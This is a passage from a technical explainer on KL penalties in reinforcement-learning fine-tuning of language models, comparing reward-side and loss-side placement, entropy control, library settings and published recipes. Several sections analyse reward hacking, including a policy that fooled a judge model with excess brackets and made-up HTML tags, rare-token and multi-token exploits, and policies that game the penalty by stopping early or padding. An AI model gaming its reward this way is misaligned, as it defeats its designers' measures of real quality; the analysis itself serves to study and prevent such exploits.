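The difference probably has more to do with data than with placement. The KL penalty measures drift only on responses to the training prompts, so it misses changes in how the model answers reading-comprehension questions if no training prompt resembles them. Raising β keeps the model closer to the reference model on the training prompts, which lowers reward and protects other abilities only indirectly. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text.

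A moderate KL penalty still helped with the learned reward model. Performance was poor with coefficients of 0 and 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. When training on checkable answers, by contrast, zero is often a good choice.

### Training without a penalty

Many recent methods for training on math and code leave out the penalty. DAPO, the GRPO variant described earlier, is the usual example. *A Comedy of Estimators* summarizes the argument that removing the penalty lets the model explore further from its starting point and saves the memory needed for a reference model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, also drops the penalty, arguing that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, stays reliable as the policy changes.

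DAPO's results don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty, because DAPO also changes the clipping limits and filters the prompts. Experiments that vary only β are more useful. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained 150-million-parameter models with PPO and found that they performed about as well with β set to 0 as with the default of 0.001. The models had seen several styles of math solution in pretraining, and reinforcement learning made them converge on one, short programs. Only a higher β changed this. A small penalty can therefore have almost no effect on what the model learns.

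*RLP* (2025) uses reinforcement learning in pretraining, rewarding a model for thoughts that help it predict the text that follows. In its ablation, a token-level KL penalty toward a fixed reference did not improve the overall score and increased memory use and time per step. The best setting, with 16 samples per context and no penalty, scored 42.17 percent overall. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists four earlier works that report better performance with the KL coefficient β set to 0.

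Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily make the policy drift without limit. Lambert shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with β = 0. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward rose while the KL from the original model increased and then fluctuated. Lambert describes the run as healthy. Learning from a model's own samples tends to favor solutions close to the original even without an explicit penalty.

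The results differ when the reward covers only part of what the designers need. *MAGNIFIED* (2026) trained a model that plans a vehicle's movements from images and text. Removing the KL loss worsened both the planning and the imitation of recorded driving. A weight of 0.1 gave the lowest rates of collisions and of leaving the road, and larger weights gave worse results. The reward in the ablation counted only overlaps with other objects, so the penalty probably helped preserve driving behavior that this reward didn't measure.

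*Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that scores documents for relevance. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only to predict relevance scores lost much of its ability to write and recall facts, while a version trained with a KL penalty stayed close to the original model. This part of the training fitted scores directly instead of using reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence about narrow objectives in general.

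*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that removing the penalty is often unwise, because language models choose among a huge number of actions and receive few rewards. But it accepts the main objection to a fixed reference, that the penalty becomes an obstacle once the model has to change a lot to improve.

One compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference to the current policy. Liu and colleagues say that ProRL (2025), a recipe for unusually long training, solves the performance problem with such resets, and they credit its KL penalty with long-term stability. ProRL uses k2 in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* also notes earlier work in which resets closed the gap between training with and without a penalty.

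As with iterative GRPO, resetting the reference model does not limit the total drift over a long run. This may be acceptable if the goal is stable updates, but retaining the original model's habits requires a fixed reference or other data that tests for those habits.

### Entropy bonuses for language models

Without a penalty, the policy often undergoes entropy collapse, meaning it gives nearly all its probability to one next token at each position. Different attempts at the same problem then become almost identical, so the trainer has little to compare.

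*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Cui and colleagues, explains the collapse with a covariance. Suppose an update changes the logit of each possible token in proportion to its advantage A, with a small step size η. The entropy then changes by approximately

−η Cov(log π, A)

Entropy falls when likely tokens have higher advantages than unlikely ones. In the hotel example, suppose the plain summary, which has probability 0.9, earns a reward of 1 and the gushing one earns 0. The advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.198, and the update lowers entropy. If the gushing summary earns the reward instead, the covariance is −0.198 and entropy rises until the two summaries are equally likely. A capable model usually already prefers good tokens, so most updates lower entropy.

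Cui and colleagues also fit a curve that relates the score R to the entropy H:

R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are positive constants for a given model and dataset. On this curve, the model gains performance by using up entropy, and the score can't exceed b − a, which it reaches when H = 0.

The traditional remedy is a local entropy bonus in the loss. It is hard to tune for language models because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose a model must choose the one correct token out of 50,257 at each of 1,000 positions, and earns a reward of 1 only if it makes no mistake. With a local bonus of weight τ, the fixed-point formula from the maximum-entropy section gives the odds of the correct token at each position as

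exp(V/τ) / 50,256

where V is the probability of getting all the remaining tokens right. Working backward from the last token, the model succeeds 98.7 percent of the time at τ = 0.045 and almost never at τ = 0.05. At the higher weight, small errors near the end lower the value of being right earlier. The bonus then has more influence on earlier tokens, which causes more errors still. Real text often has many acceptable next tokens, so the exact threshold doesn't carry over, but the example shows how a slightly larger bonus can turn a confident model into a random one.

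*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports both failures in successive versions of one search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. The fourth raised the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, but this was not enough. The fifth used Clip-Cov, one of the methods from Cui and colleagues, and entropy settled after some oscillation. This is one project on a small budget, but its results fit the narrow range in the example.

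Clip-Cov blocks the gradient for a small number of tokens that contribute most to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. KL-Cov instead applies a KL penalty toward the previous policy, only on such tokens. Both methods act on the tokens where entropy is lost, rather than encouraging randomness at every position. KL-Cov puts its penalty in the loss and weights it differently for each token, which isn't possible with a single β for the whole response.

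*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, puts entropy in the advantage. For each token, the method adds

min(αH, |A|/κ)

where H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, treated as a constant, and α and κ are settings. The authors want to encourage longer and deeper reasoning at uncertain points, rather than uncertainty as such.

H does not depend on which token the model samples, unlike the −log π that maximum-entropy methods add to the reward. When αH is the smaller of the two quantities at a position, the added term therefore acts as a baseline and contributes nothing to the average gradient.

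The cap does have an average effect, because |A| depends on whether the response was correct. Take a large group with pass rate p and rewards of 0 and 1. Where the cap always applies, the added term multiplies the average push toward correct answers by

1 + (1 − 2p)/κ

With κ = 2, the multiplier is 1.4 for a question with a pass rate of 10 percent and 0.6 for one with a pass rate of 90 percent. On average, the method therefore gives more weight to hard questions at uncertain tokens. Any benefit may come from this reweighting as much as from exploration. An experiment that applied the same multiplier without measuring entropy could test this.

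Entropy followed no simple rule in the KL experiments either. In Liu and colleagues' runs, k2 in the loss kept slightly more entropy than k3. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, training with k1 in the reward led to less entropy than k3 in the loss but a higher score. More entropy at the end of training is therefore not a reliable sign of a better model.

### What libraries and published recipes use

Training libraries make the choice of placement a matter of a few settings, and the settings differ. *A Comedy of Estimators* gives instructions for putting k1 in the reward:

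| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| verl | Turn on `use_kl_in_reward` and set `kl_penalty` to `kl` |
| OpenRLHF | Leave `use_kl_loss` off and set `kl_estimator` to `k1` |
| SkyRL | Turn on `use_kl_in_reward` and set `kl_estimator_type` to `k1` |

In verl and SkyRL, an engineer has to request the reward-side penalty. OpenRLHF puts the penalty in the reward unless the engineer turns on the KL loss, for which it has adopted the k2 estimator, following Liu and colleagues. Prime-RL appears to have removed its loss-side KL term.

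According to Lambert, open-instruct, the training code behind the OLMo models, uses a fixed β of 0.05 and puts the penalty directly in the loss. The healthy OLMo 2 run with β = 0 used the same code, so a library's default is not a reliable sign of the setting used for a particular model. The developers of TRL, a Hugging Face library, removed its controller for adjusting β toward a target KL in a later rewrite. Tang and Munos list TRL and open-instruct among the projects that their criticism of loss-side penalties may affect.

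Published recipes show a similar variety:

| Recipe | Penalty toward a reference |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | In the reward, with a separate pretraining term |
| DeepSeekMath (2024) | k3 in the loss |
| DAPO (2025) | None |
| ProRL (2025) | k2 in the loss, with reference resets |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | k3 in the loss, multiplied by the importance ratio |
| GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax (2026) | None |

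The GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi K3 recipe has no reference policy. Lambert connects this trend to long tasks with tools, where drift from the sampling policy is the greater danger. In TMax, training became less stable when the model took more than ten turns in a task, but not when it took fewer than five.

These recipes use far larger models and longer tasks than most of the controlled comparisons, which used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, trained mainly on math. Their developers also changed many other parts of training. The recipes show that large models can train well without a penalty when a program checks the answers. They provide little evidence about whether the penalty works better in the reward or in the loss when one is needed.

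## Which placement is easier to exploit?

A faulty reward is usually easier to exploit when the penalty is in the loss. k3 in the loss does little to discourage responses that were extremely rare under the reference, and any token-by-token loss can miss an exploit that spreads over many tokens. k1 in the reward handles both cases better, but the policy can exploit the penalty itself by ending responses early. These conclusions rest mainly on derivations, because experiments on reward exploitation have mostly addressed other questions.

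### A rare exploit

Suppose a model can answer a customer's question in three ways. Under the reference, an ordinary answer has a probability of about 0.9, a good answer 0.1, and a string of symbols that confuses the reward model 0.000001. The proxy reward, the measured score that training maximizes, is 0 for the ordinary answer, 1 for the good one and 2 for the symbols, which are in fact worthless. If the whole response counts as one decision, the optimal policies are:

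| β | Good answer, reverse KL | Symbols, reverse KL | Good answer, forward KL | Symbols, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 0.0003% | 17.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.0006% | 10.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.15 | 98.1% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 91.8% |
| 0.1 | 81.9% | 18.0% | 1.0% | 94.5% |

k1 in the reward aims at the reverse-KL policies and k3 in the loss at the forward-KL ones. At β = 1, the reverse-KL policy hardly ever writes the symbols, and the forward-KL policy writes them almost half the time.

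The difference comes from how the penalty grows. Suppose training has raised the probability of the symbols to 1 percent, 10,000 times the reference's. With k1 in the reward and β = 1, the penalty on a sample of the symbols is log 10,000 ≈ 9.2. The net multiplier is 2 − 9.2 = −7.2, so the update makes the symbols rarer. With k3 in the loss, the penalty's coefficient levels off at 1, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the net multiplier is about 1. This is above the average of about 0.12 over all responses, so the update makes the symbols more common.

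The total penalties differ in the same way. If a policy writes the symbols half the time and otherwise follows the reference, its forward KL is log 2 ≈ 0.69, whether the reference's probability for the symbols is one in a million or one in 10^60. Its reverse KL is 6.2 in the first case and 68 in the second.

Equal values of β don't mean equally strong penalties, so comparing along a row of the table could be unfair to forward KL. But no value of β gives a good result with forward KL here. When β is above about 1.8, the symbols stay rare, but the good answer's probability never exceeds 18 percent. When β is below 1.8, the symbols get all the probability left over from the other two answers. Reverse KL favors the good answer over a wide range of β, but it also fails when β is below about 0.087, where the symbols become more likely than the good answer.

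### An exploit spread over many tokens

Trainers usually compute a loss-side penalty token by token, which creates a different weakness. Suppose the exploit is a sequence of 20 tokens, and the reference gives each one a probability of 0.01 after the tokens before it. Completing the sequence earns a reward of 2, and leaving it at any point earns 0. With β = 0.04, the probabilities of the exploit at the end of training are:

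| Penalty | Exploit |
|---|---|
| k1 in reward, full return-to-go | practically 0% |
| k2 in loss, token by token | practically 100% |
| k3 in loss, token by token | about 60% |

With k1 in the reward, the penalty on the first token includes the drift at all 20 tokens. Each token adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, for a total of 92. Multiplied by β, this is 3.7, more than the exploit's reward of 2. With k2 in the loss, the penalty on each token includes only that token's own 4.6 nats, or 0.18 after multiplying by β, while the token is still credited with the entire reward. This doesn't prevent the exploit, even though the penalty uses the right direction of KL at every token.

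k3 penalizes each token even less, by at most 0.04. It does somewhat better than k2 because forward KL keeps 2 to 3 percent of the probability at each position on other tokens, and over 20 tokens these small chances of leaving the sequence add up. The same effect also interrupts good answers that need many unusual tokens.

These figures describe where training would end if the policy found the exploit, which it may never do. If a response's probability stays at one in a million, a run that samples 320,000 responses has a 27 percent chance of producing it at least once. No run would produce the 20-token sequence by luck. Training can reach such an exploit only if partial versions also raise the score, so that each step makes the next one more likely.

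### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

An exact reverse-KL penalty doesn't guarantee good results with a faulty reward either. Gao and colleagues tested this using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. They called its scores the gold reward, labeled comparisons with them, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then used PPO to optimize a policy against a proxy, with the KL penalty in the reward.

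At any given KL from the starting policy, a larger penalty gave a higher proxy score but about the same gold score, which widened the gap between them. The penalty also made the gold score level off sooner, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues therefore set β to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. They warn that the penalty's effect may be especially sensitive to the training settings.

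The result also complicates comparisons between placements. Tang and Munos measure the training reward gained for a given amount of drift, which is reasonable when a program checks the answers. But with a faulty reward model, a policy that gains more proxy reward for the same drift may just be exploiting the model's errors more efficiently.

More recent experiments found a larger benefit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a KL penalty with no penalty and with a method of their own, which penalizes the size of the policy gradient. Their method favors solutions where small changes to the policy barely change the reward, on the theory that exploits tend to be narrow peaks. They trained Qwen2.5 models on chat, with a learned reward model, and on grade-school math, where either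 a rule or a small language model judged the answers:

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat win rate, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat win rate, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math accuracy, model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math accuracy, model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
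| Math accuracy, rule as judge, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Math accuracy, rule as judge, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

All the chat runs used early stopping, including those without a KL penalty, so in these runs the penalty improved on early stopping alone. But the stopping rule relied on the win rate during training and may have missed the best point to stop.

The KL penalty helped most where the policy could exploit the scoring. Without a penalty, the policy learned to add excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which earned high scores from the judging model. The larger policy model's true accuracy fell from 37.5 percent before training to 1.9 percent. When a rule assigned the scores instead, the KL penalty made almost no difference to the larger model's accuracy and lowered the smaller one's by 8 points.

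Ackermann and colleagues didn't compare placements. *A Comedy of Estimators* compared them, but it rewarded correct answers and didn't measure reward hacking, which is the exploitation of a faulty reward. A literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that both varied the placement and measured reward hacking.

The placements also share a weakness when a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward. The optimal policy then keeps them in the same proportions as the reference, whatever β is. The penalty can stop training from removing hacks as well as from spreading them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a setting where training by itself made hacks less common among accepted answers than in the original model. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

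### Extreme errors in the reward

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how extreme the reward's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that are the sum of true quality and an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference in reverse KL.

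Suppose the reference policy has a 1/t² chance of writing a response whose reward error is above t. Another policy can copy the reference except once in 100,000 responses, when it writes one with an error above a million. This raises its average reward by at least about 10, but its reverse KL from the reference is only 0.00015. Its true quality is practically unchanged, so the extra reward comes from the error.

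If the chance falls like e^(−t) instead, the error is light-tailed, and the same policy has a reverse KL of about 10. Its forward KL is 0.00001 for either kind of error, because forward KL depends on how much probability the policy takes from ordinary responses and hardly at all on how rare the exploit was. A forward-KL penalty can therefore fail even with light-tailed errors if the reward has no upper limit.

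Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also used an optimizer to search for sequences that one of the reward models overrated. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its probability under the Llama model was about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote this sequence in 1 percent of its responses would raise the average reward by about 0.02, with a reverse KL of 13.4 and a forward KL of only 0.01. With β = 0.04, the penalty would be 0.53 under reverse KL, far more than the gain, and 0.0004 under forward KL. The exploit would therefore raise the penalized reward only under forward KL, although ordinary sampling would never find it.

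The theorem shows that harmful policies exist close to the reference, but Kwa and colleagues stress that training may not find them. They also prove that if true quality has no upper limit, and the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, then weakening the reverse-KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. They doubt that the error is independent in practice.

Limiting the reward is a simple protection against exploitation. GRPO's normalization effectively does this, since no advantage in a group of 64 can exceed √63 ≈ 7.9. This limits how much one extreme score can affect an update, but it doesn't stop the policy from moving toward the output that received it.

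### Small changes that lead to unusual states

A policy can also exploit a reward without looking unusual at any single step. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a controller that chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the original policy's doses, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

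A penalty on actions compares the doses in each state and finds little difference. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize the difference between the states and actions that the two policies visit over time. Their theory starts from the correlation c between the proxy and true rewards on the base policy's own behavior. With each reward's gain over the base policy measured in its own standard deviations, they prove that

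true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²))/c

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the policies' visit distributions. If the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. Chi-squared grows much faster than KL when something rare becomes common, which is also why χPO uses it.

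The experiments covered simulated traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and a small grid world. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty, and higher values are better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
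| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the worst exploitation. In glucose control, however, the penalty on actions did not improve on the base policy, while the penalty on visits raised the true reward by a third.

Part of this difference could come from placement. Laidlaw and colleagues put the penalty on visits in the reward, where it affects earlier decisions through the returns. They estimate it with a second network that learns to distinguish the two policies' visits. They describe the penalty on actions as a term that can be added to the loss, where it would not account for later drift. But placement probably doesn't explain the glucose result. The doses stay close to the base policy's throughout, so the total penalty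 on them would be small even if it were in the reward.

For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because the prompt and reply fully describe what happened. Models that use tools or hold long conversations are closer to the glucose controller, since small changes in their output can lead to situations that rarely arose under the reference policy.

### What an exact penalty guarantees

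The penalty can be understood as protection against a worst-case error in the reward. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that the policy that maximizes a regularized objective is also optimal for a reward chosen by an adversary. The adversary tries to make the achievable reward as low as possible, but its objective includes a term, determined by the regularizer, that penalizes departures from the original reward.

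For a single decision with a reverse-KL penalty, the relation is

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = min over r′ of (E_π[r′] + β log E_ref[exp((r − r′)/β)])

where E_π and E_ref are averages over the policy's and the reference's responses. In the hotel example with β = 1, the adversary replaces the rewards of 0 and 1 with 0.16 for both summaries.

The adversary doesn't have to exist for this to be useful. If r is the proxy reward and r′ the true one, the relation gives a guarantee:

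true reward ≥ penalized proxy reward − β log E_ref[exp((r − r′)/β)]

The last term is the most that the error can add to any policy's penalized score. In the example with the string of symbols, the proxy overrates one response by 2. At β = 1, the term is 0.000006, because the response is so rare under the reference. At β = 0.1, it is 0.62, so the guarantee is much weaker.

Forward KL has a similar guarantee, but the amount subtracted, about 0.31 at β = 1 and 1.6 at β = 0.1, hardly depends on how rare the overrated response is. The guarantee can therefore protect against small errors, but not against a large error on a response that the reference almost never generates.

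The theorem applies to the exact objective, so its guarantee holds for k1 in the reward when training reaches the optimum. It generally doesn't hold for a token-by-token loss, because the updates need not maximize any single objective. A policy trained with k2 in the loss can therefore end up exploiting the 20-token sequence, even though k2 penalizes reverse KL at every token.

### Exploiting the penalty by stopping early

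A policy can exploit a penalty in the reward by avoiding the penalty to raise its return, instead of doing the task better. The easiest way is to write less, as Gu and colleagues' models did when they output empty responses. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025) warns that the same incentive could keep a model from learning to reason at length.

Suppose a model can solve a problem in 1,000 tokens with a 60 percent chance of success, or in 100 tokens with a 30 percent chance. Its log-ratios average 0.01 per token, and β = 0.05.

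| | Success rate | Total penalty | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 100 tokens | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A reward-side penalty favors the short solution, even though that solution is correct half as often as the long one. A token-by-token penalty in the loss doesn't create this incentive to stop early, so the policy still learns to prefer the long solution. With the reward-side penalty, the incentive is absent at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, and grows as the policy drifts.

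The short solution scores higher under the exact objective, so stopping early isn't an error in the gradient. It is a problem only if the designer wanted to limit how far the model's writing drifts without discouraging long answers. Many reward models score long answers too highly, and with those the penalty may help by accident. But length is only part of overoptimization. In DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found that a correction for length didn't stop true quality from falling and may have made the fall worse.

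Dividing the penalty by the number of tokens removes the incentive to stop early, but it lets the policy lower its penalty by padding the response. If a 100-token response has log-ratios that add up to 5, its average penalty is 0.05β per token. Adding 900 tokens that the policy and the reference predict equally well lowers the average to 0.005β. Wang and colleagues suspected the same effect in distillation.

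Measurements of response length are weak evidence of how strong these incentives are. Ye and colleagues trained with PPO and a KL penalty in the reward, and added a bonus for length partly to compensate for the penalty. Without the bonus, a Qwen model's responses got longer on math but not on code, and a Llama model's didn't get longer on math. The penalty therefore didn't always prevent longer responses, but Ye and colleagues never varied it, so their results don't show how much it limited length.

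PPO also affects response length independently of KL. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives that when the factor λ in the advantage estimate is below 1, PPO favors shorter responses if the final reward is positive and longer ones if it is negative. A useful test would hold these settings fixed and only move the penalty between the reward and the loss, but a search found no such comparison.

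An entropy reward can create the opposite incentive, as with the robot that did the splits and waited for the time limit. Putting k3 in the reward causes a different problem. The penalty is never negative, but once the policy has drifted far enough from the reference, the penalty's updates push it further away on average, even when the task reward is perfect.

### When the signs flip

A bug can make either the reward or the penalty work against its purpose. Ziegler and colleagues describe a code change that flipped the sign of the reward while they were training a model to write positive continuations. They say this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty.

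Their account makes sense if the sign change applied to the combined reward. With the penalty inside the reward, reversing r − β log(π/π_ref) gives −r + β log(π/π_ref), which rewards both bad text and drift. Flipping the penalty's sign as well gives −r − β log(π/π_ref), which rewards bad text but still penalizes drift. Training therefore pushed the model toward the worst possible ratings while keeping its English fluent.

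Human raters scored the model's output during training, with instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. Because the reward was reversed, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest giving every rater a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to halt an assembly line.

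When the penalty is in the loss, a single sign error can reverse the task reward and leave the penalty intact. The model then stays fluent while it learns to do the opposite of what its designers want. When the penalty is in the reward, reversing the combined reward also rewards drift from the reference model, and the resulting gibberish is much easier to notice.
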